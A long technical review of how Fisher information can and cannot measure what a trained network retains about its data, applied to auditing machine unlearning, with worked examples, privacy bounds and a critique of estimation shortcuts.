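So far the formula uses the Hessian. If training stopped short of a minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and the formula would then imply that noise in those directions lowers the loss without limit. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix avoids this problem, because the Fisher matrix never has negative curvature. Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* also gives a practical reason for the replacement. For classifiers, the Fisher matrix equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, in which positive and negative contributions from different examples cannot cancel, so a subset of the data gives a more reliable estimate.

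The Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a term that weights the curvature of the network's outputs by the prediction errors. Achille and colleagues argue that these errors are close to zero once the network predicts almost all training examples correctly, so the two matrices nearly agree. This works if the outputs are logits. However, their lemma writes the loss as the negative logarithm of the output, so the outputs are probabilities. The derivative of that loss at a perfect prediction is −1 rather than 0, and the first term is then the empirical Fisher matrix. Even with logits, the difference between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix can stay large relative to the Fisher matrix.

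The companion paper gives a different reason for the two matrices to agree, that w* is a critical point of the loss, but this is not enough. At a critical point, the errors multiplied by the first derivatives of the logits add up to zero, whereas the matrices agree only if the errors multiplied by the second derivatives add up to zero.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) raise a stronger objection in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. They argue that, with fixed training labels, the equivalence holds only if the model gives every label probability 1, which would require infinite weights in a softmax classifier. The objection concerns the empirical Fisher, so it does not rule out using the Fisher matrix, but it does apply to putting squared gradients at recorded labels into the coding formula. Within single fully connected layers, the paper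 found that the diagonal entries of the gradient covariance grew roughly as a power of the Hessian's entries. It proves that the exponent of such a fit lies between 1 and 2, and the exponent was above 1 for cross-entropy loss. With an exponent of 2, squared gradients would make a weight with 100 times another's curvature appear to have 10,000 times as much.

In networks of rectified units, the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix have the same diagonal entries, so their traces are equal. Their log-determinants can still differ, because a log-determinant also depends on the off-diagonal entries. Martens states that the two matrices are equal wherever such a network is differentiable, but mixed derivatives between weights in different layers can make their off-diagonal entries differ.

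The best support for replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix is empirical. Thomas and colleagues tested a formula that uses the inverse Hessian and the covariance of the gradients to predict the gap between training and test loss. When they used the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian, the predictions were almost as good. They tested small networks, and the result may not hold for large ones.

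Another possible error is to use a Fisher matrix averaged over the examples when the formula needs the sum, which is the average multiplied by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, this error lowers each sharply curved direction's contribution to the formula's result by about 5.4 nats.

### The experimental evidence

Achille and colleagues trained a three-layer network to sort points in a plane into two classes, and computed its Fisher matrix directly from the definition. The matrix's log-determinant rose during training as the boundary between the classes became more complicated, with small bumps when the network learned a new feature. This fits the idea that a more complicated solution needs more precise weights, although the evidence comes from one small network on one simple task.

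The companion paper tests the coding cost on real images by training a convolutional network to minimise the complexity at many values of β, then plotting the loss against the information in the weights. On simple datasets such as MNIST's handwritten digits, the loss fell quickly with only a little information. CIFAR-100, which has photographs in a hundred classes, needed more. When the labels were random, the loss fell slowly and almost in a straight line, as expected if the network has to memorise each label separately. The coding cost therefore tracks how hard a dataset is to fit, and the rate at which the loss falls as information increases distinguishes learning a pattern from memorising.

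A further experiment compares Fisher information with Shannon information. Computing the mutual information requires training on many datasets, so Achille and colleagues used a model with one parameter θ. Each dataset contains 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean drawn at random between −1 and 1. The model estimates this mean as φ(θ), where φ is a fixed function that takes the same value at several settings of θ and is steeper near zero. Many solutions therefore fit the data equally well but differ in curvature.

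With smaller batches, training ended more often at the flatter solutions, and the Fisher and Shannon information fell together. Achille and colleagues explain this by the randomness of small batches, which tends to move the parameter out of sharp minima. They argue that training effectively minimises the loss plus a multiple of the log-determinant, and that this multiple increases with the step size and decreases as the batches get larger. The law they cite for this assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, which is not true of stochastic gradient descent, so they rely on later work that extends the law. They also derive an approximate link between the two kinds of information that involves how the trained weights respond to changes in the data.

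Their largest test trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs. After 30 epochs, the Fisher trace was smaller when training used smaller batches or fewer of the ten classes. This also fits the theory, but the derivation produces a different quantity, not the trace.

Two quantities that move in the same direction as batch size changes are not necessarily interchangeable. In the one-parameter model, the mutual information was about 4 nats, while the information in the weights under the best Gaussian P was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the Fisher-based bound is loose by orders of magnitude, even in so simple a case. The excess is the term KL(Q̄ ‖ P), which is large when a single Gaussian fits the spread of trained parameters badly.

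The size of that gap is hard to reconcile with the formula. For one weight and the best λ, the average KL divergence is half the average logarithm of the ratio between λ² and the noise variance. An average of 4,000 nats would need a ratio of about e^8,000, which is far too large for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The direction of the gap is certain, because the average KL divergence is at least the mutual information for any choice of P.

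### How much the number depends on the code

Achille and colleagues stress that P and Q are arbitrary, and compare choosing them to choosing a unit of measurement. This comparison understates the effect of the choice, because changing λ or β alters the ratios between values, while changing from nats to bits multiplies every value by the same factor. With λ = β = 1, a weight with curvature 100 contributes 19 times as many nats as one with curvature 1, leaving out the terms for the size of the weights. If β is 0.01 instead, the two weights contribute 4.11 and 1.81 nats, a ratio of only 2.3.

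Letting λ grow without limit does not remove the need to choose it. In the companion paper, this limit gives ½ log det F + ½ k log λ², plus bounded terms, and the second term grows to infinity. The first term also fails in networks of rectified units, where one can double some weights and halve others without changing any output. The score has no component in the direction of such a change, so the determinant of the Fisher matrix is exactly zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. With a finite λ, this direction contributes nothing to the curvature term, and the total stays finite.

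A different Gaussian code gives a different measure. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that P and Q have proportional covariance matrices. The log-determinant and trace terms are then constant, so the divergence varies only with the distance between the two centres. After further approximations, the measure is ΔᵀFΔ, where F is summed over the examples and Δ is the change in the weights since a preliminary round of training. F is computed from training gradients, so it is an empirical Fisher. A weight with curvature 100 that ends where it started adds nothing to this measure, but it adds 1.81 nats plus w²/2 under the other code. During training, this measure showed an initial fitting phase followed by a compression phase, whereas Achille and colleagues describe a log-determinant that grows as the network learns.

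Curvature may also be the wrong property to measure. If the loss rises as w⁴, its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Gaussian formula assigns no bits to the weight's precision even though disturbing the weight raises the loss. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out that the classical theory of description length assumes a Fisher matrix with no zero directions, which is false for neural networks. They instead measure how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the tolerated rise in loss, ε, goes to zero. For one weight, this volume shrinks as ε^(1/2) if the loss rises as w² and as ε^(1/4) if it rises as w⁴. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the volume does not shrink. The exponent is called the learning coefficient. The number of bits needed to describe the weights grows as this coefficient times the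 logarithm of the number of examples, and curvature affects only smaller terms.

To test this, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of values needed grew almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient. Those estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method, but the result supports the idea that precision measures a model's complexity. It also casts doubt on using the log-determinant to calculate that complexity for large networks.

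### From a coding cost to information about a dataset

The argument therefore supports only the claim that, given a P, a β and weights at a minimum of the loss, the log-determinant approximates how precisely one must store the weights to perform the task. Becker and Liebig choose the Fisher matrix based on a stronger claim, that it "already measures the amount of information" that the parameters carry about a dataset, and they cite only a statistics textbook for this. They read each diagonal entry as the information in one parameter and add the entries to get a total. The coding argument supports neither step, because the code length grows with the logarithm of the curvature and depends on λ and β.

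The paper's experiments also conflict with the claim. Training raised the efficacy score on the target data, which means the empirical Fisher trace fell. If the trace measured how much information the parameters hold about those images, the network would have held more before training than after.

Achille and colleagues look at how the description length of the weights changes with β. They do not treat its absolute value as an amount of knowledge about the labels because, they write, the description of the weights in typical networks is much larger than the labels. For example, the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain at most about 115,000 nats, and a network with ten million weights exceeds that if describing each weight takes just 0.012 nats.

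For unlearning, the most serious limitation is that the measure does not show which examples supplied the information. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are sums over examples, so we can compute how much each example adds to the curvature. But this amount reflects how sensitive the example's prediction currently is to the weights, not whether the model trained on it. In a logistic model, an input the model has never seen adds exactly as much to the Fisher matrix as an identical input from the training set. The derivation also requires that the weights minimise the loss on the dataset being measured, and after successful unlearning there is no reason to expect this for the forget set.

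Deleting data can raise the coding cost. For the coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses, the trained parameter is 0.7 and the Fisher value is 47.6. With λ = β = 1, the coding cost is 1.70 nats, including the term for the parameter's size. Deleting a head and retraining on the other nine tosses changes the parameter to 0.667 and lowers the coding cost to 1.60 nats, while deleting a tail instead changes the parameter to 0.778 and raises the coding cost to 1.80 nats. Both deletions are exact, so neither retrained parameter contains any information about the deleted toss.

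## Information about the parameters or information about the data

In the coding argument, the data are fixed and the weights vary. To judge whether someone could recover a deleted example, an auditor needs the Fisher information about the data, which uses derivatives with respect to the data instead of the weights. It can behave quite differently from the usual Fisher matrix. For example, in a model that only averages five numbers, exact deletion of one number reduces the information about that number to zero but increases the empirical Fisher.

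### Exchanging the known and the unknown

The Cramér–Rao bound gives the usual Fisher matrix its statistical meaning. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value, whatever that value is. Under the bound, the variance of any unbiased estimator of a parameter is at least one divided by the Fisher information. The coin's standard error of 0.14 is the square root of this limit for estimating the coin's bias from ten tosses.

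Hannun and colleagues exchange the roles, so the likelihood becomes p(w|D), the probability density with which training on a dataset D produces the weights w. The Fisher information about the data is

I(D) = −E[∇² log p(w|D)]

where the derivatives are with respect to every number in the dataset and the expectation runs over the randomness in training. For n examples, each with d features and a label, this matrix has n(d + 1) rows, whereas the usual Fisher matrix has one row per weight. Hannun and colleagues define the Fisher information loss, η, as the square root of the largest eigenvalue. An unbiased estimate of any number in the dataset then has a variance of at least 1/η². To get the loss for one example, or for one attribute such as age, one keeps only the rows and columns that belong to it.

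The definition requires p(w|D) to be a smooth density, but training with a fixed random seed produces a single set of weights for a given dataset. Varying the seed produces a distribution over weights, but nobody can write down its density for a neural network. Hannun and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights.

The formula for this noise is easiest to derive with one unknown number x and one weight. Suppose training turns x into f(x), and the developer releases w = f(x) + noise. Apart from a constant, the log density of w is −(w − f(x))²/(2σ²), and its derivative with respect to x is (w − f(x))f′(x)/σ². The average of (w − f(x))² is σ², so the average squared derivative is f′(x)²/σ². With many weights and many data values, this becomes

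I(D) = JᵀJ/σ²

where J is the table of derivatives of each trained weight with respect to each number in the data. The information is large when a small change in the data moves the weights far compared with the noise.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, apply the same formula to split inference, where a phone runs a network's first layers and sends the results to a server. Here J measures how those layers respond to an input, so software can compute it directly from the network. J is much harder to compute for training data because it then measures how the whole training run responds to an example.

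### The mean of five numbers

For example, a model might treat the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 as draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The trained parameter is their average, 4. The developer adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to this value before releasing it.

Raising any of the five numbers by 1 raises the average by 1/5, so the information about each number is 0.2²/0.1² = 4. An unbiased estimate of the last number therefore has a standard deviation of at least 1/√4 = 0.5. An attacker who knows the first four numbers can reach this limit by multiplying the released value by five and subtracting their sum, 10. The result is the last number, also 10, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

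The usual Fisher value is 1 for each number, because the log density has the same curvature everywhere. The empirical Fisher is the squared distance from the mean, which is 36 for the number 10 and 0 for the number 4. But an attacker who sees the released mean learns exactly as much about the 4 as about the 10, so an example with zero gradient can be as exposed as any other.

### The effect of an example on a linear model

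For linear models, Hannun and colleagues obtain J without retraining. At the trained weights, the gradient of the total loss is zero. If one example changes slightly, the weights must move until the gradient is zero again. Let H be the Hessian of the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights, and let B be the derivative of the example's own gradient with respect to its features and label. The two effects on the gradient must cancel, which gives

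J = −H⁻¹B

For the mean, each number has the loss ½(θ − x)² and the gradient θ − x, so B is −1. H is 5, and J is 1/5, as before.

In linear regression with the loss ½(wᵀx − y)², B is xwᵀ + (wᵀx − y)I for the features and −x for the label. In logistic regression, where π is the predicted probability of label 1, these become π(1 − π)xwᵀ + (π − y)I and −x. A perfectly fitted example has a zero residual and therefore a zero gradient, but the other terms of B remain. In linear regression, the information about the label is xᵀH⁻²x/σ², which doesn't depend on the residual. It is large for examples whose features are unusual in the dataset, because the weights are most sensitive to the labels of those examples.

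### Experiments with real data

Hannun and colleagues trained linear and logistic models to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 12,665 images, and planes from cars, using 10,000 photographs. They first scaled each image to a length of at most 1 and reduced it to 20 numbers. With noise of σ = 1, the average η per example in linear regression was 0.040 for the digits and 0.26 for the photographs. In logistic regression it was 0.027 and 0.32. Because η is inversely proportional to σ, reducing σ to 0.01 would raise the digits' average in linear regression from 0.040 to 4, and no unbiased estimate could then have a standard deviation below 0.25.

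The images with the largest η were unusual, while those with the smallest were typically written 1s and small planes against a blue sky. Exposure also depended on the model. Only 24 digits and 34 photographs were among the 100 most exposed images under both linear and logistic regression.

Hannun and colleagues plotted η for 2,000 digits against each example's loss and the length of its gradient. Examples with a low η always had a low loss, but a high η occurred across the whole range of losses and gradient lengths. Each example contributes the squared length of its gradient to the trace of the empirical Fisher, so a small contribution is poor evidence that an attacker would learn little about the example.

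They also tested whether η predicts the success of an attack. They used a dataset of 4,819 patients that records the dose of the blood thinner warfarin each patient needs and which of three variants of a gene the patient has. The attacker knows everything except one patient's variant, retrains the model with each possible variant, and picks the one that gives weights closest to the released weights. The attack became less accurate as η fell. With enough noise to bring the average η down to about 0.001, the model resisted both this attack and a weaker one that used only its predictions, and it lost little accuracy.

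The tenth of people with the highest η were initially much more vulnerable than the tenth with the lowest, both on this dataset and on census data, where the attacker guessed marital status. Hannun and colleagues then reweighted the training examples until everyone had the same η, and the attack became about equally accurate for all ten groups. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing η also changed the vulnerability.

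Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, extended the measure to neural networks whose training adds noise at every step. They proved that the information in the final weights is at most the expected sum of the information from each step. Measuring a step's information requires the derivative of an example's gradient with respect to the example's pixels, so they replaced rectified units with smooth ones and estimated the trace from 50 randomly chosen input coordinates at a time. They say the amount of computation these second derivatives require is an obstacle to using the method on larger models.

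### How the two matrices fit together

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that it has covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the usual Fisher matrix summed over the training data and β is a positive number. This is the noise that the coding argument recommends when the prior distribution is very wide. If F is treated as fixed, the same derivation gives

I(D) = JᵀFJ/β

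The usual Fisher matrix is therefore one factor in the information about the data. It determines how much a given movement of the weights matters, and J determines how far a change in the data moves them. Becker and Liebig's measure has no counterpart to J.

In the example of the five numbers, F is 5 and J is 1/5. Setting β to 0.05 gives a noise variance of 0.05/5 = 0.01, as before, and the information about each number is (1/5) × 5 × (1/5)/0.05 = 4.

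A larger F can mean less information about the data, because J also depends on F. In linear regression with unit variance, and in logistic regression, H equals F if there is no penalty on the weights. Then J is −F⁻¹B, and the formula becomes BᵀF⁻¹B/β, in which F appears only as its inverse. With fifty numbers instead of five, F rises from 5 to 50, but the information about each number falls from 4 to 0.4 at the same β. If the noise itself stays at 0.1, the information falls to 0.04. Adding more numbers determines the mean more precisely but reduces the influence of each number on it.

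Achille and colleagues arrive at the same product in their Proposition 2.9, which approximates the Shannon information between the weights and the dataset. With the constants worked out, their result is

I(w; D) ≈ H(D) − E[½ log((2πeβ)ᵏ / det(JᵀFJ))]

Here H(D) is the entropy of the dataset (not the Hessian), and k is how many numbers describe the dataset. Their printed version has β instead of βᵏ, but β is correct only when k is 1. They conclude that training stores less information when the minimum is flatter, which makes F smaller, or when training is more stable, which makes J smaller. The regression example shows that one can't always change F without changing J.

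The approximation assumes that the weights almost identify the dataset. This fails for the five numbers because a single mean can't identify them. JᵀFJ has five identical rows, so its determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. The formula suits families of datasets described by a few numbers, such as the settings of a program that generates the data.

Achille and colleagues also measured the effect of replacing one example. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten 0s and 1s, replaced one randomly chosen example with another from the dataset, and trained again with the same seed and starting point. The final weights moved only a short distance relative to the curvature of the loss. They interpret this as a sign that the network was not memorising that example. The experiment covers only one case, but it shows how to estimate the missing factor by retraining when no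 formula for J exists.

Treating F as fixed is exact for the mean, where F is the count of the numbers. In regression, F depends on the inputs, so the noise covariance βF⁻¹ changes with the data and carries information about them. The full formula accounts for this with a second term, which is never negative, so JᵀFJ/β, which omits this term, can understate the information. Adding more noise of the same shape does not reduce the second term, because β cancels out of it.

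### Deleting the 10

Suppose someone asks the developer to delete the number 10. Retraining on 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves the mean from 4 to 2.5. The deleted number no longer affects the released value, so J and the retained information are both zero for that number. The usual Fisher value at the number 10 is still 1. The empirical value there rises from 36 to (10 − 2.5)² = 56.25, because the number now lies further from the mean. The empirical value therefore does not measure retained information, since it rose when exact deletion reduced that information to zero.

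Suppose the developer subtracts a fixed 10 from the original mean instead of retraining. The result is −6, and the empirical value rises to 256. Anyone who knows about the subtraction can add the 10 back, so the deleted number is as easy to recover as before.

| Released value, before noise | Fisher value at 10 | Empirical Fisher at 10 | Information about the deleted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mean, 4 | 1 | 36 | 4 |
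| Mean retrained without the 10, 2.5 | 1 | 56.25 | 0 |
| Original mean minus a fixed 10, −6 | 1 | 256 | 4 |

A shift in the other direction is just as misleading. Adding a fixed 6 to the original mean gives 10, where the empirical value is zero, but the information about the deleted number is still 4. A procedure that uses the forget set, however, can make that set easier to recover. If the developer instead subtracts whatever number the person wants deleted, J becomes 1/5 − 1 = −4/5 and the information rises from 4 to 64.

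A developer could also subtract a fixed 1.5 from the original mean, which gives 2.5, the same value as exact retraining. The two releases then have the same parameter, the same Fisher matrix and the same empirical Fisher on any dataset, but the information about the deleted number is 4 after the subtraction and zero after retraining. An auditor cannot distinguish the two cases using only the weights and the forget set. To find J, the auditor has to know how the developer trained the model and then unlearned the data.

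Exact deletion also increases the information about the people who remain. Changing any of the other four numbers by 1 now moves the mean by 1/4 instead of 1/5, so the information about each one rises from 4 to 6.25.

### Attackers who guess

The Cramér–Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and real attackers have no reason to be unbiased. Hannun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that an attacker estimating several numbers at once can lower the total error by accepting some bias. They add that this can't happen with a single number, which is true only in the sense that no estimator has lower error than the unbiased one at every possible value. A biased estimator can still do better at some values, as when an attacker always guesses 10 and the number is 10.

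Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, give a more realistic example, an attacker who knows the average of the population and guesses it every time. The expected squared error is then the population's variance, however little the release reveals. They replace the Cramér–Rao bound with the van Trees inequality, which covers every attack and averages over the population. For a single number, the expected squared error is at least

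1/(average information from the release + information in the population's distribution)

If the five numbers came from a normal population with a standard deviation of 3, the second term would be 1/9. With noise of 0.1, including this term barely lowers the bound on the squared error, from 0.25 to 0.243. With noise of 1, the information from the release falls to 0.04, and the Cramér–Rao bound rises to 25. But guessing the population mean gives an expected squared error of 9, and the van Trees bound is 6.6. The Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimates is most misleading when the release contains little information, because the best estimate then depends mostly on prior knowledge. For real images, the population term has to be estimated, and Maeng and colleagues warn that a poor estimate can make the bound wrong.

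The same problem affects how Guo and colleagues interpret their results. Their digit images have pixel values between 0 and 1, and they treat a mean squared error of 1 as perfect privacy. For one private classifier, the bound exceeded 1 for every training image, so they concluded that all the images were safe from reconstruction. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, point out that an attacker who ignores the model and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of at most 0.25. Guo and colleagues also found that a real attack's error was below the bound on some images, which they attribute to the attack's bias. The ranking was more reliable. In that test, the attack's error closely followed the bound, and the attack perfectly recovered the images with the most information.

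Bourne and Allison avoid the assumption by limiting how many bits the entire noisy training run can reveal about one record, and combining this limit with the entropy of the population. For a classifier of celebrity faces trained under a privacy setting that practitioners consider weak, they show that no attack can reduce the average pixel error below 51% of that of the best guess made without the model. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point below its non-private version. The guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker may still reconstruct particular faces more accurately.

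### What the attacker already knows

Using only one example's block of the matrix means assuming that the attacker knows all the other examples. Hannun and colleagues prove that this is the cautious choice, because an attacker who knows less can't do better with an unbiased estimator, and such an attacker may do much worse. For example, someone who sees only the mean of the five numbers can estimate their sum but has no unbiased way to estimate any one of them. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a similar example from linear regression. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the line y = x, and so do (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the fitted line can't reveal which pair the developer used. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that, without prior knowledge of the data, existing reconstruction methods for neural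 networks have infinitely many solutions, which may be arbitrarily far from the true training set.

Deleting an example can give an attacker the information needed to reconstruct it. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has a linear regression model from before a deletion and the exactly retrained model from after it. The difference between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the covariance matrix of the features, points in the direction of the deleted example. The attacker can estimate that matrix from public data, without access to the training set. On image classifiers with a single trained layer, the attack produced recognisable copies of deleted photographs, even though every model had been retrained in full.

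An attacker with both releases can estimate the deleted number in the five-number example in the same way. Five times the old mean minus four times the new one is 5 × 4 − 4 × 2.5 = 10. With noise of 0.1 in each release, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.64, even if the attacker knows none of the other numbers. The value of zero after exact deletion therefore applies only to the new release on its own, and someone who kept the old release can still estimate the deleted number.

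To show that nothing about the deleted number remains, the Fisher information must be zero at every value the number could have had. Zero at one value isn't enough, because the derivative there describes only small changes around it, although Guo and colleagues write that a model with zero Fisher information loss reveals nothing about the example. Suppose the developer had released the median of the five numbers, which is 3. Changing the 10 slightly doesn't move the median, so the information at that value is zero. But if the noise is small, an attacker who knows the other four numbers can infer from a median of 3 that the missing one is at least 3. Exact retraining passes this stricter test, because the deleted number has no effect whatever its value.

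Finally, information about an example's value differs from information about whether the developer used it. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) treats whether the target data was used as the unknown quantity and applies the Cramér–Rao bound to it. If the fifth number had been 2.5 instead of 10, the mean would be 2.5 with or without it. The release would still have an information of 4 about the number's value for an attacker who knew the number was included, but it would give no evidence about whether the number was included. Which one an auditor should measure depends on what the deletion is supposed to hide.

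## Computing the matrix for a neural network and reducing it to one number

The product JᵀFJ and the trace in the efficacy score both require computing a matrix, and the choices made in computing it can change the result by orders of magnitude. One example is Becker and Liebig's digit classifier, which has 784 input pixels, layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 units, and a total of 567,434 weights and biases. The largest forget set in their experiments is all 100 training images of the digit 3.

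### Choosing the inputs and the labels

The analyst first chooses which inputs to compute the matrix on, because the same network can have a very different matrix on the forget set than on the retain set. A matrix computed on the forget set describes how sensitive the network's predictions for those images are to changes in the weights.

The exact method uses every class as a label for each image. It computes the score for each class, squares it, and weights it by the probability that the model gives that class. This takes one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per class per image, or 1,000 passes for 100 images and ten classes. Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, computed exact values for 8,192 photographs in 100 classes, which takes 819,200 passes. The exact method is rarely practical for language models because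 they have tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position in a text.

Drawing one label per input from the model's own predictions takes less computation. This gives the right answer on average, but it is unreliable when the model is confident. Suppose the one-weight logistic model assigns a label a probability of 0.999. The Fisher value is then 0.000999, but the squared score is 0.000001 if the likely label is drawn and 0.998 if the other one is. With 100 such examples, there is a 90% chance that every draw produces the likely label. The estimate is then 0.000001, about a thousand times too small, and if the likely labels are also the recorded ones, it is identical to the empirical Fisher. A forget set may well consist of memorised examples on which the model is this confident.

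*Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) divides the sampling variance of each diagonal entry into a part due to the choice of inputs and a part due to the random labels. An analyst who uses the whole forget set has only the label part, and can reduce it by drawing more labels per image. Soen and Sun write that this part disappears as the network's predictions become certain, but the corresponding standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the Fisher value. In the one-weight model at probability 0.999, the standard deviation of a single draw is 32 times the Fisher value.

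Sun's estimator avoids this problem with one backward pass per batch. For every input and class, it multiplies the log-probability by a random sign and by the square root of the class's probability, treated as a constant, then adds up the results. The gradient of this total has one entry per weight. The squared entries estimate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and their sum estimates the trace. The random signs make the cross terms average to zero. The standard deviation of each diagonal estimate is at most √2 times the true value, however confident the model is. For a single example in the one-weight model at probability 0.999, the estimate is either 0.00094 or 0.00106. Repeating this with new signs and averaging reduces the error further.

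Sun tested this on six combinations of network and task, covering text, photographs and speech. The average relative error of the diagonal entries was between 11% and 22%. The empirical Fisher, which is a different quantity because it uses the recorded labels, had an error of 17% when classifying photographs into 100 classes. But its error was 54 times the true value for a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, and 57 times for a speech network. These large errors may not come from the labels alone, because Sun allowed each method one backward pass per batch. One pass normally gives only the sum of the examples' gradients, and the empirical Fisher needs each gradient separately.

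The Fisher matrix can also be estimated from second derivatives. Soen and Sun compared them with squared scores in a four-layer digit classifier with smooth units, drawing 5,000 labels for an image. Squared scores varied less in the first three layers, but in the last layer the second derivatives did not vary at all. They conclude that networks of rectified units can use only squared scores, because these networks are not smooth everywhere. This conclusion seems too strict, because the observed information of such a network normally has the same diagonal as the Fisher matrix, so no sampling is needed. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation that second derivatives require.

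For language models, the analyst must also decide where the text before each predicted token comes from. *Complete-SVD* takes it from a dataset and samples only the next token at each position from the model, so the matrix for a text is a sum over positions. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), on reinforcement learning, samples entire responses from the model. When measuring information about a forget set of documents, the preceding text has to come from those documents, because the model's own responses may never resemble them.

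In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, Gido van de Ven compares several label rules in elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on one task after another and penalises changes to weights with large Fisher values. He tests them on the CIFAR-10 photographs, split into five tasks of two classes each.

| Calculation | Average accuracy over 30 runs | Extra training time |
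|---|---|---|
| All classes, all images | 84.9% | 345 seconds |
| All classes, 500 images per task | 84.6% | 41 seconds |
| One sampled label, all images | 83.8% | 190 seconds |
| Recorded labels, all images | 83.3% | 190 seconds |
| No penalty | 69.5% | none |

Van de Ven recommends saving time by using fewer images rather than a faster label rule. The evidence for this is weak, because the 0.8-point gap between the 500-image version and the sampled-label version is smaller than its standard error of about 1 point. The exact method is practical anyway for a forget set of 100 images.

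### Squaring before averaging

The Fisher matrix requires the analyst to square each example's gradient first and average afterwards. For a batch of B examples whose gradients for one weight are g₁ to g_B, reversing the order gives

(mean of g)² = (1/B²) · (Σ gᵢ² + Σ gᵢgⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different examples. These cross terms can cancel the squares completely. For the coin with seven heads and three tails, the score at θ = 0.7 is 1.43 for each head and −3.33 for each tail. The squares add up to 47.6, but the scores themselves add up to zero, and so does the square of their average. The same happens in any model at a minimum of its training loss if the batch is the whole training set.

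If the labels are sampled from the model, the cross terms in the squared batch-average gradient average to zero, because the draws are independent and each score has mean zero. Multiplying the squared batch-average gradient by the batch size B therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared gradient. *Sophia* (2023), which describes an optimiser for language models, uses this estimate to avoid computing a separate gradient for each example. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* sums the entries of the same estimator for each prompt to estimate the Fisher trace.

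This shortcut fails with recorded labels, but people often use it anyway. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, normally returns only a batch's combined gradient. Van de Ven found that two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square that combined gradient, and suspects that most published results in the field rely on this version. On an easy digit task, it matched the exact method's 99% accuracy, but only with a penalty multiplier that was orders of magnitude larger. Tuning the multiplier separately for each method compensated for the error, but someone who reports the trace itself has no multiplier to correct it.

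Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested a substitute that needs even less computation. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of squared batch gradients during training. This average resembles the empirical Fisher diagonal and is already available when training ends. Computing the diagonal separately took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours in their six tests, whereas loading Adam's values took less than a second. The substitute worked about as well as the separately computed diagonal for tasks such as merging models and choosing which weights to delete. Most of these tasks depend only on the relative sizes of the entries. In continual learning, where absolute size matters, leaving out the correction for scale lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 75.3% to 61.5%.

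Adam's values are unsuitable for checking unlearning, even with the right scale. They cover whatever data the optimiser processed, not the forget set, and they include gradients from earlier weights. With Adam's usual setting of 0.999, a gradient's influence falls to 37% after about 1,000 steps. (Li and colleagues put this at 10,000 steps, but 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is already 0.37.)

For a fully connected layer, the trace of the Fisher information matrix can be computed without storing a separate weight gradient for each example. For one example, let a be the layer's input and g the gradient with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. The weight gradient is the outer product gaᵀ, whose squared entries add up to |g|²|a|². The biases add another |g|², so the computation needs only the lengths of a and g for each example.

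The analyst must also choose between a sum and an average over examples. Software usually averages the loss over a batch of B examples, which divides each example's gradient by B and its squared gradient by B². For language models, an average per token also differs from an average per document by the number of tokens. Readers can easily correct for these factors if the report states them.

### How much of the matrix to keep

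The full matrix for the digit classifier has 322 billion entries and would take 1.3 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Keeping just the blocks for weights within the same layer saves only about half of that, because the first layer's block alone takes 646 gigabytes. The diagonal takes 2.3 megabytes but discards every relationship between weights.

A layer's exact block is the average, over examples, of every product of an entry of aaᵀ with an entry of ggᵀ. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates this block by averaging aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately, then multiplying the averages. *GraSS* (2025) explains that this assumes a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. For the digit classifier, K-FAC requires storing about 1.3 million numbers.

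When this assumption fails, even the trace is wrong. Suppose one image has |a|² = 1 and |g|² = 1, and another has |a|² = 3 and |g|² = 3. The average of |a|²|g|² is 5, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 4. If the two |g|² values are swapped, the correct value is 3, and K-FAC still gives 4.

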